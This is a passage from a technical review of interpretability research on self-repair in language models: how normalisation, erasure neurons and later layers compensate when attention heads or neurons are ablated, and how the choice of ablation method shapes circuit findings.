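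For many of these heads, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. The same was true in larger and smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. Each head makes large direct contributions on only a few tokens, so the researchers compared models on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but ablating them generally still did some harm.

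In Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For heads 20.14 and 23.1, the direct effect barely predicted the damage from ablation. Since 20.14 often made large direct contributions, later parts of the model may have been replacing nearly everything it added. On some tokens, the repair was larger than the original contribution. Smaller ablations did not produce cleaner results, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism or fixed percentage would describe the results.

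Self-repair also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models compute each layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel from the same input, so no head or neuron could have responded to the removal of a last-layer head. Only the final normalisation could have changed.

### Repair by normalisation

Calculations of direct effects hold the normalisation divisor fixed, but a real ablation changes it. The resulting effect on the logit is easy to derive.

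Let r be the final stream, S its divisor and u the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct token, with the learned constants of the normalisation step absorbed into it. Ignoring any added constant, the logit is

logit = (r · u) / S

Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream by some vector Δh, and the divisor becomes S′. The new logit is

new logit = (r · u + Δh · u) / S′

By definition, r · u equals S × logit, and Δh · u equals S × (change in direct effect), where the direct effect uses the original divisor. Substituting both and subtracting the original logit gives

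change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If the divisor stays the same, S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly as much as the direct effect does. If the divisor shrinks, S/S′ is above 1 and the whole remaining logit grows.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation lowers the head's direct effect by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, even though no component reacted. A change of 2% in the divisor matters this much because it applies to the entire logit, which is far larger than one head's share of it. With a slightly larger ratio, the repair overshoots:

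| S/S′ | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 1.04 | +0.08 | 0.58 |

This explains how zero ablation of a helpful head in the last layer can raise the correct token's logit. The gain is partly illusory, because the same rescaling also raises the logits of other likely tokens. Suppose a competing token has a logit of 5 and the head had no effect on it. At a ratio of 1.02, its logit rises to 5.10 while the correct token's falls to 14.79. The gap between them is then 0.31 smaller than before the ablation, so rescaling restores only 0.19 of the gap. Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect large when it exceeds 1, and direct effects occasionally reach 4.

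The divisor tends to shrink because heads that help predict the same token write vectors that point partly in the same direction. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 9 and the head adds 1 in the same direction, for a total length of 10. Replacing the head's output with an unrelated vector of length 1, at right angles to the rest, gives a length of √(81 + 1), or about 9.06, so the ratio of the old length to the new one is 1.10. If the original output had also been at right angles to the rest, the length would not have changed. A head with a large direct effect is more likely to be aligned with the rest of the stream, since other components are probably predicting the same token.

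The researchers checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it showed the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, S/S′ exceeded 1 in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can change the divisor most because it removes the head's vector without replacing it.

To estimate how much self-repair comes from normalisation, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from each head's total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the normalisation divisor. Across many layers and models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect.

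Rushing and Nanda stress that this figure is rough. Dividing by a direct effect near zero gives absurd percentages, so they used only the tokens with the highest direct effects and capped each percentage between 0 and 100. Capping can change an average considerably. For example, the mean of −50%, 20% and 200% is 57% before capping and 40% after. They add that the result could partly reflect normalisation repairing more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens, and much less on the rest.

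They also describe the 30% in two ways, sometimes as a share of the direct effect, which is how it was calculated, and sometimes as a share of all self-repair. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 1.0, total self-repair is 0.6 and normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

Later estimates suggest that normalisation often contributes little to compensation. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backup heads in GPT-2 Small with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. About 80% of the growth in the documented backup heads' ablation effects remained, and the search separated these heads from others better, with a score of 0.983 instead of 0.941. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes to normalisation at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked in four newer models, although it measured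 narrower components on a different task.

A more direct approach is to remove the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara, 2025) did this for every size of GPT-2 by fine-tuning the models to work without it. Prediction loss rose by only 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. With no divisor to change, unembedding gives the exact direct effect of each component. Any self-repair in these models would have to come from later heads and MLP layers, so they are natural candidates for repeating the Pythia experiments.

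### Erasure neurons

The Chinchilla study measured erasure for whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so each neuron has its own direct effect.

Researchers ablated head 10.11, in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M, and selected the tokens on which the last MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they then found the neuron whose direct effect had risen most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, while the last MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit. A layer can therefore raise the correct token's logit overall even though some of its neurons lower it, and measuring only the whole layer would miss those neurons.

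A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. The researchers ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

The selection makes these results look somewhat tidier than they are. Picking the largest of 11,008 changes on every token would produce a large number even if the changes were mostly noise, and it favours neurons whose effects started low. The researchers estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely changed, while the other 40% changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. The contributions of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron typically had a negative effect beforehand, so the others near the top were mostly not erasing.

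The neurons also differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most for head 10.11 on each token, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. They suggest that different neurons may suppress different groups of related tokens. If so, disabling one fixed set of erasure neurons would not remove self-repair from a model.

### The iterative-inference hypothesis

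None of these mechanisms explains why a model would have several heads that can do the same job at different depths. Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative-inference hypothesis as an explanation, which grew out of earlier work on image networks whose layers also add to a running sum. The hypothesis is that the residual stream holds a provisional prediction of the next token and each layer reduces the error in it, whereas in a conventional circuit each layer carries out a particular step and passes the result to the next.

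Suppose heads in layers 9, 10 and 11 can all copy a name, and an earlier component has added a signal that a name is needed. The head in layer 9 copies the name, and its output also makes the later heads less active. If researchers ablate the head in layer 9, the signal is still present and the head in layer 10 copies the name instead. This backup requires no separate mechanism, because the head in layer 10 would do the same on any input where the name had not yet been copied.

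Several observations fit this account. When researchers apply the unembedding to the residual stream partway through a model, they often get a plausible prediction that improves with each layer. Models also remain fairly accurate without their final layer.

In an experiment of their own, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to that same head's input. In GPT-2 Medium, head 21.1 then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew when they added three or five times its output. This would be expected if a head's output carries a signal that the job is done. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some showed a mixture of both effects. Adding several times a head's normal output may also put the model in a state that no text could produce.

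Their other evidence concerned the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. On more general text, these heads sometimes copy names in the intact model, so they don't serve only as backups. They also copied names on the indirect-object task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the test amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer between the two groups. It confirms that the backups respond when the earlier heads are missing, which was already known.

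There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other heads do not make up for the loss of previous token heads and induction heads. Some circuits also depend on a definite order of steps, as when the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. The hypothesis may therefore apply only to jobs that several layers can perform independently, such as copying a likely word. It does not explain the effect of normalisation, which repairs logits whether or not any later head could do the ablated head's job. Rushing and Nanda warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects of putting the model into an unnatural state.

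More recent work gives the hypothesis some indirect support. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that later layers have minimal effect on future predictions. It also found no evidence that models use their extra layers for longer chains of computation in mathematical tasks. Both results are consistent with late layers mainly refining the current prediction, but neither tests whether those layers would compensate for a missing head.

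Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Over about 100,000 tokens, adjacent layers had an average similarity of around −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. This complicates the idea of steady refinement. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

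To see whether the second layer was responding to the first, the researchers scaled the first layer's contribution up or down before the second layer received it. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the second layer often added something similar to what was missing, especially early in the network. In a linear approximation, the second layer cancelled some directions in the first layer's contribution almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

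Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might use the surrounding digits to decide which to remove. This would be a form of iterative inference, but they did not test it. It also does not explain the earlier findings. GPT-2 shows no such reversal between adjacent layers, yet GPT-2 Small has the best-documented backup heads. The reversal is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas the erasure in Chinchilla 7B came from late MLP layers.

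### Tests in other models

Chinchilla 7B and the Pythia models are several generations old. Later work has mostly tested related effects in other open models, using different measurements, rather than repeating either study.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) looked for self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data instead of text. The experiments skipped, repeated or swapped layers and then measured how well the model could predict after each remaining layer. In some cases, performance dropped sharply just after the disturbance but recovered by the final layer. One of the models, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover from disturbances in its early layers. Similarly, early-layer ablations had large total effects in the Chinchilla study.

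A language model that reuses its layers showed the opposite of backup. *Accordion* (2026) tested whether the effects of removing layers add up, citing the Hydra effect as its reason. Its model runs some layers twice, and the experiment removed only what chosen layers added on their second pass. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction loss by amounts that summed to 24.65 thousandths of a nat (a unit of information based on natural logarithms) per token. Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. Counting added loss as a negative effect, the three-layer equivalent of the interaction score is −8.07 − (−24.65) = 16.58, and its positive sign suggests that the layers depend on each other. A second pass through two of the layers may be of little use, or even harmful, without the third.

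Other experiments suggest that the amount of backup depends on how long a model has trained. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in Pythia-14M that attend to words that settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. After 2,000 training steps, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. The two heads are in the same layer and run in parallel, so neither could have responded to the loss of the other. Their roles apparently overlapped early in training, and later one head produced almost all of their combined effect.

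Fine-tuning can also increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used Rushing and Nanda's definition to track self-repair of name mover head 9.9 during further training on the indirect-object task. Self-repair increased roughly linearly for a time, then changed abruptly. The paper presents this as an initial investigation, and results from a single head cannot establish whether such increases are typical.

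## Whether compensation exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an October 2026 preprint, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the component that compensates for an ablation already opposes the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation merely releases this opposition. The compensation appears to be new when the component did little in the intact model but supports the answer after the ablation.

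Since the weights stay fixed, a later component computes the same function of its input before and during the ablation. The disagreement is about the shape of that function. If compensation is a reaction, a backup component should hardly change when the main component weakens a little, and respond only once the signal falls below some level. If the backup component already opposes the main component before the ablation, even a slight weakening should produce a proportional response.

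Deleting a component can't show whether compensation exists beforehand, because it gives only two measurements, one with the component's signal and one without. A backup response that turns on only when the signal is gone and one that changes linearly with the signal could both fit those measurements. Gong and colleagues call backup heads dormant until the main heads are gone, but their method also compares only those two states. Distinguishing the two kinds of response requires weakening the main component gradually.

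### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are identical except for the fact they assert. Take a component's activations on the two statements. Let m be their average and Δ the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the statement the model is reading. If an experimenter replaces the component's activation with v, the dose is

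λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

When v is the component's own activation, λ is 1 and the model is intact. When v is the midpoint m, λ is 0 and the component no longer distinguishes the two statements. When v is the partner's activation, λ is −1 and the component signals the opposite answer.

Zero ablation gives very uneven doses on this scale. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner. Then m is 2, Δ is −4, and setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives λ = −1, a complete reversal. If the activations are instead 3 and 2, m is 2.5, Δ is −1, and the same ablation gives λ = −5, far beyond what either statement produces. On the false statements, the doses are +1 and +5, so zero ablation leaves the first neuron unchanged and exaggerates the second neuron's signal.

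Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose on a single pair can still be large because the formula divides by Δ, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in these experiments. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the substitute. A statement of the same kind gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1.

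### The affine law

The researchers measure a later component's contribution at a given dose by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the main component receives the same dose. The contribution is the resulting drop in the model's margin, which is the logits of the correct verdict minus those of the incorrect one. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. This is a total effect, whereas the Chinchilla and Pythia studies tracked changes in direct effects.

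They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 0, the main component has the same activation on both statements, so "own" is what the later component contributes using information from sources other than the main component. The slope γ is how much the later component's contribution depends on the main component. The researchers call a later component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

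Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. In the intact model (λ = 1), the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes +1 at λ = 0 and +4 in the reversed model (λ = −1). Someone who saw only the intact and reversed models would conclude that the component had switched from opposing the correct verdict to acting as a backup, although it followed the same rule throughout.

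The rise to +4 requires swapping the main component's activations between the two statements. An ordinary ablation inserts the same fixed value on both, which always gives them opposite doses, like the −5 and +5 above. The paper's derivation shows that the contribution depends on the average of the two doses, which is 0 in this case. Zero or mean ablation would therefore take this component from −2 to +1 and no further, removing the opposition without reversing the signal.

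### True and false statements in four models

The researchers tested the law on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took about 1,200 known facts and made a false version of each by substituting another answer of the same type. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false and measured the logits at the answer position. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

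They then looked for the neurons that carry the verdict, which they call the core. Llama has one core neuron and the other three models have two each. Swapping the core's activations for the partner's reduced the margin, summed over the two statements, by 52.7 to 56.6%. Completely reversing the verdict would reduce it by 200%, so the swap moved the models roughly a quarter of the way to a full reversal, and describing the core as carrying more than half of the effect, as the researchers do, is generous. All the models still answered correctly on average after the swap.

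To choose later components, the researchers searched the weights for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They found 81 components that the core could influence. Of these, 54 were MLP neurons, and most of the rest were parts of attention heads. Slopes were reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components.

| Model | Core's share | Components tested | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² | Correlation with weights |
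|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Counterweights varied greatly in size. One Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.1 in the intact model, summed over both statements, and +1.1 at λ = −1. Over the same range, Qwen's strongest counterweight went from −5.7 to −1.0. It still opposed the correct verdict after a full reversal and supported it only at λ = −3, a more extreme value than the statements can produce. Llama's strongest counterweight went from −0.10 to +0.04, on a total margin of 7.8.

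The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence against an abrupt switch, at least for most of these components.

It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out points with about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve with about a sixth. So the responses bend, but allowing for this changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. Beyond λ = −1, most responses level off and the law fails.

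If the opposition is built into the model, it should be visible in the weights. The researchers compared the direction in which each core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions each later component reads. Components whose reading directions matched the core's output more closely tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82. The comparison does not show the sign of the slope, so it cannot distinguish components that oppose the core from those that relay its output. It also predicts the size of a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

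The same components responded in the base versions of the four models, so instruction tuning did not create the effect. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the counterweights restored only 6% to 11% of the margin that the swap destroyed. This is far below the roughly 70% in the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, although the two measures differ.

### The heads in GPT-2 Small

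Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect-object circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes.

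Copy suppression head 10.7 dominates the result with a slope of −0.89. The next steepest slope is −0.13, for backup head 11.2. A head that lowers whatever the name movers raise should have a strongly negative slope, so the law is consistent with the earlier account of 10.7 but adds little to it.

The paper's evidence of standing opposition is weakest for the heads most naturally described as backups. In the intact model, heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave the most like name movers of any in these later layers, which makes them the best candidates for true spares. They have the three shallowest slopes of the ten, and the slopes of 10.1 and 10.6 are indistinguishable from zero. The experiment left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, though, so it was a milder disturbance than removing all three.

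Head 10.0 is one of the seven counterweights, although it normally raises the correct name. A head counts as a counterweight because of how its contribution changes with the core, so it can still support the correct answer in the intact model.

The remaining exception, negative head 11.10, had a curved response. When the researchers included 10.7 in the core, the curve straightened and the slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that whether a head fits the law can depend on which other heads the experimenter controls. The count of seven is also somewhat fragile. If the measurements from the intact model are left out, two of the reachable heads no longer have reliable slopes, and one head that the core cannot reach now does. If the reference values come from the true/false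 experiments instead, all ten heads have reliable slopes.

### Normalisation at 4.5% and at 30%

The researchers also checked whether the final normalisation could make a later component appear to compensate, using 50 pairs per model in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling multiplies a component's contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn a negative contribution positive. For one strong counterweight in each model, they calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the growth in its contribution. In half of the 12 cases, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction.

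Rushing and Nanda had credited normalisation with repairing around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. The two figures are compatible because they are percentages of different things. In the earlier worked example, rescaling by 2% added 0.30 to a logit of 15, which would be 30% of the direct effect of a head that contributed 1.0. The same rescaling changes a counterweight's contribution from −2 to −2.04. If that contribution actually rises to +1, rescaling explains none of the increase of 3, because its effect is in the opposite direction and only about 1% as large. Rescaling can therefore provide much of the repair to the whole logit while barely changing the contribution of any single later component.

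The tasks and interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda measured a single token's logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured a gap between two groups of answers, which rescaling affects less. Ahmad and colleagues also swapped a neuron's activation instead of replacing a whole head's output. Removing a large contribution tends to shrink the stream, but a swap puts an opposing contribution in its place and may even lengthen the stream. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletions.

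### Reaction or standing opposition

The strongest evidence for a standing opposition is that some components lower the margin in the intact model. According to the fitted lines, 27 of the 34 counterweights in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral do so. Llama's results are less clear. The lines put the contributions of 13 of its 18 counterweights within 0.005 of zero in the intact model, so there is hardly any opposition for an ablation to release.

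A negative slope alone does not establish opposition, because ordinary redundancy produces one too. Take the earlier network whose output is min(1, A + B), and let A and B both be 1 on a true statement and 0 on its partner. A dose of λ sets A to (1 + λ)/2 on the true statement. With B working, the output is 1. With B replaced by its partner value of 0, the output is (1 + λ)/2, so B contributes

E(λ) = 1 − (1 + λ)/2 = 0.5 − 0.5λ

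B is a spare that matters more as A weakens. Its activation is 1 at every dose, and it never opposes A. Yet this case fits the affine law perfectly, with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, and B counts as a counterweight. The law describes how a component's importance changes, and both opposition and redundancy can produce the same line.

Some of the measured components fit this pattern, including a Mistral neuron that promotes "poorly" and "incorrect", with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. Its contribution is close to zero in the intact model and would rise to 0.19 at λ = −1. An ordinary ablation study would classify it as a dormant backup, while under the affine law it is a counterweight whose two influences happen to cancel. The two descriptions of such a component make the same predictions about the intact and ablated models and differ only at the doses in between.

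Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured suppression and backup separately on the indirect-object task. They use the term "retrieval heads" for heads that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. After ablating some of these, they split the repair into three parts: suppressing heads subtracting less, all other heads and MLP layers contributing more, and normalisation. In the intact GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads lowered the margin by 0.41. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removed 0.32 of this suppression, out of a total repair of 0.97. The other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

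A head that stops suppressing an answer can restore at most the amount it was suppressing. Repair in GPT-2 XL was more than twice the suppression in the intact model, so releasing that suppression cannot explain all of the repair. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, in which every compensator visibly pushes the other way before the ablation. It doesn't refute the affine law, because a component whose opposing and supporting influences roughly cancel would fall into the second part of the split. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether such components respond in proportion to the damage.

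Their comparison across model sizes better supports the idea of standing opposition. They compared six Pythia models at the same level of damage, a loss of 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Pythia-410M, the smallest, had about 1.1 logits of suppression in the intact model, and its release made up for roughly 73% of the loss. Pythia-12B, the largest, had only 0.2 logits of suppression, and its release made up for little more than 10%. Ablation released more suppression where there was more to begin with. But the response from other attention heads also shrank with model size, from about 80% of the loss remaining after the release to about 9%, so suppression is not the only thing that changes as models grow.

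Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads without removing them, by rounding the attention weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Compensation evidently does not require removing a component, as one would expect if later components respond to any weakening of the signal.

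The larger claim, that one mechanism explains self-repair in general, goes well beyond the evidence. Apart from the small test on GPT-2, the results come from a single true/false task with the answer read at one position. The researchers selected later components because the words these components promoted were easy to interpret, and they say that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to that selection. We would also expect almost any smooth network to respond roughly in proportion to a small enough disturbance, and swapping one or two neurons disturbs it much less than ablating a layer. The Hydra effect might involve thresholds that these experiments never reached.

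The preprint is only days old, and nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication. According to the preprint, its claim would be wrong in any setting where a component is almost independent of the main one in the intact model and starts to contribute only when the main one is ablated. The researchers concede that their experiments do not rule out such components. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 are obvious ones to check, since both had slopes near zero when the researchers disturbed only two of the three name movers.

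## Removing groups of components and searching for a second circuit

If a model has a complete second circuit for some behaviour, the behaviour should survive the removal of the whole circuit that normally produces it. The GPT-2 Small experiments came close to testing this. About half the margin remained after researchers removed the name movers and the eight documented backups, but those heads are only the last stage of the circuit. More recent studies have removed whole circuits, or tested every subset of a group of neurons, to find out what else in a network could produce the same behaviour.

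### A second search in four models

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish people from things. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. For each prompt, they took the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people and subtracted the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They kept a pair of prompts only if the model favored the correct category on both, which was true of about half the pairs.

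Their circuits are sets of connections between components. The discovery method estimates, from gradients, how much the score would change if a connection carried its activation from the other prompt in the pair. The researchers ranked the connections by this estimate and built circuits from the top of the list. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the "flooded" prompt but gave the circuit's connections their activations from the "inspected" prompt:

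faithfulness = (patched score − "flooded" score) / ("inspected" score − "flooded" score)

A value of 1 means the circuit alone moves the model to the "inspected" score. The smallest circuits to reach 0.85 contained under 2% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models.

They then reversed the test, running the model on "inspected" and giving only the 20 highest-ranked connections their "flooded" activations. This removed nearly all of the model's preference for people. Finally, they deleted either those 20 connections or the whole circuit and ran the discovery method again on what was left.

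| Model | Faithfulness after ablating the top 20 | After ablating the most damaging other 20 | Best new circuit without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the whole first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

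By this measure, none of the models has a second circuit. Punzo and colleagues add that the search could have missed a diffuse backup, since finding one might require a much larger set of connections, different data or a different objective.

Ablating the top 20 connections already addresses part of this concern. All the other connections were still working, including any that formed a diffuse backup, and the score still fell almost to its "flooded" value. A new search could do better only if some of the remaining connections were interfering with others. In Llama, the best new circuit scored 0.033 and the whole damaged model scored 0.031, so the second search adds little to the ablation result.

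A bigger problem is that the researchers' cut included the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which is among the most important in the circuit. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so changing what this connection carries gives later layers information about the wrong verb, and no spare set of late components could recover the right answer from that. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, the signals that guide those heads were intact, so the backup heads could use them. A comparable test here would remove only the late MLP layers, which contribute most directly to the preference for people or things.

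The second search could also fail because the first one had already found the spare. In the toy network whose output is min(1, A + B), a discovery method might raise A and B together from 0 to 1 and average the gradient for each. The gradient is 1 until A and B both reach 0.5, where their sum is 1, and 0 after that. A and B each score 0.5, so both enter the circuit, and deleting the circuit also deletes the spare.

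Other parts of these models seem to handle the distinction in different settings. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the candidate answers, the original circuits scored between 5% and 52%, while the full models scored 84% to 94%. This could be degeneracy, but they did not test whether the components used in the new setting could replace the original circuit in the old one.

### Zero ablation and resampling on the same neurons

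The animacy study "deleted" a connection by replacing its activation with the one from the opposite prompt. Setting activations to zero instead can lead to a different conclusion about the same components, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted Yavuz's study. In it, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary, and used groups of 12 in smaller models because a group that size has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

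In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons, mainly by how much zeroing them hurt performance. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Across all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, the effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

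These are the usual signs of a group that matters to a task. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most, whether or not the right option in the other question had the same letter.

The two ablations disagree because the neurons are almost always on at the same strength. Their activations typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from their average over other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron therefore changes its activation roughly twenty times as much as resampling does. The model depends on these neurons being on, but their activations don't indicate which capital is correct. A researcher who used only zero ablation might describe them as part of a circuit for recalling capitals, while one who used only resampling would leave them out and might get a circuit that fails when everything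 outside it is set to zero.

Another experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" Here the two ablations had similar effects. For groups selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing reduced the margin between the final answer and the intermediate one by a median of 131%, enough to put the intermediate answer ahead. Inserting activations from an unrelated question reduced it by 137%, so these neurons must carry information that varies between questions.

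The choice of ablation also affects conclusions about whole circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this task, the model reads a string of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some others, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They tested five conditions, four using words from a single frequency band and one mixed, and ran the discovery method three times for each condition and model.

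The researchers tested whether connections found in only one condition, such as rare words, have a function specific to that condition. They started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in just one, and compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others. To run a circuit in isolation, they had to replace the activations on every connection outside it, and they tried three replacements.

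| Replacement outside the circuit | Pythia-160M: gain on own condition | Pythia-160M: gain on others | Pythia-1.4B: gain on own condition | Pythia-1.4B: gain on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.756 | 0.733 |
| Zero | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Mean | 0.401 | 0.386 | 0.141 | 0.093 |

Under resample ablation, the added connections helped their own condition slightly more than they helped the other conditions in all five models, by 0.016 to 0.029 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Under zero ablation, this advantage was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced the advantage.

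That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Zeroing everything outside the circuit almost stops the larger models from working, so there is hardly any gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.048 to 0.069, larger than under resampling but too variable to be statistically reliable. The researchers were more cautious about a second task, matching a verb to its subject. Only one of the five models showed a reliable advantage under resampling, and that advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but a direct comparison of the two ablations found no reliable difference. They note that a result can be significant under one ablation and not under another even if the two results do not reliably differ, which applies equally to the copying task.

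How a circuit's boundary is defined had an even larger effect. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if any of them belongs to the circuit. For the core found in all five conditions, this looser rule raised accuracy in Pythia-1.4B by 0.85 over keeping only the selected connections. Most of the core's apparent success therefore came from connections that the discovery method had excluded.

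### Several descriptions or several computations

When researchers find several circuits for one behaviour, the circuits may be different descriptions of a single computation or separate computations that can replace each other. The model has a backup only in the second case.

Suppose a network's output is A, and components B and C do nothing. Four sets of components reproduce the output and are therefore sufficient circuits: {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. All four contain A, so removing it ends the behaviour. If the output is min(1, A + B) instead, {A} and {B} are each sufficient and share no components, so removing either one preserves the behaviour.

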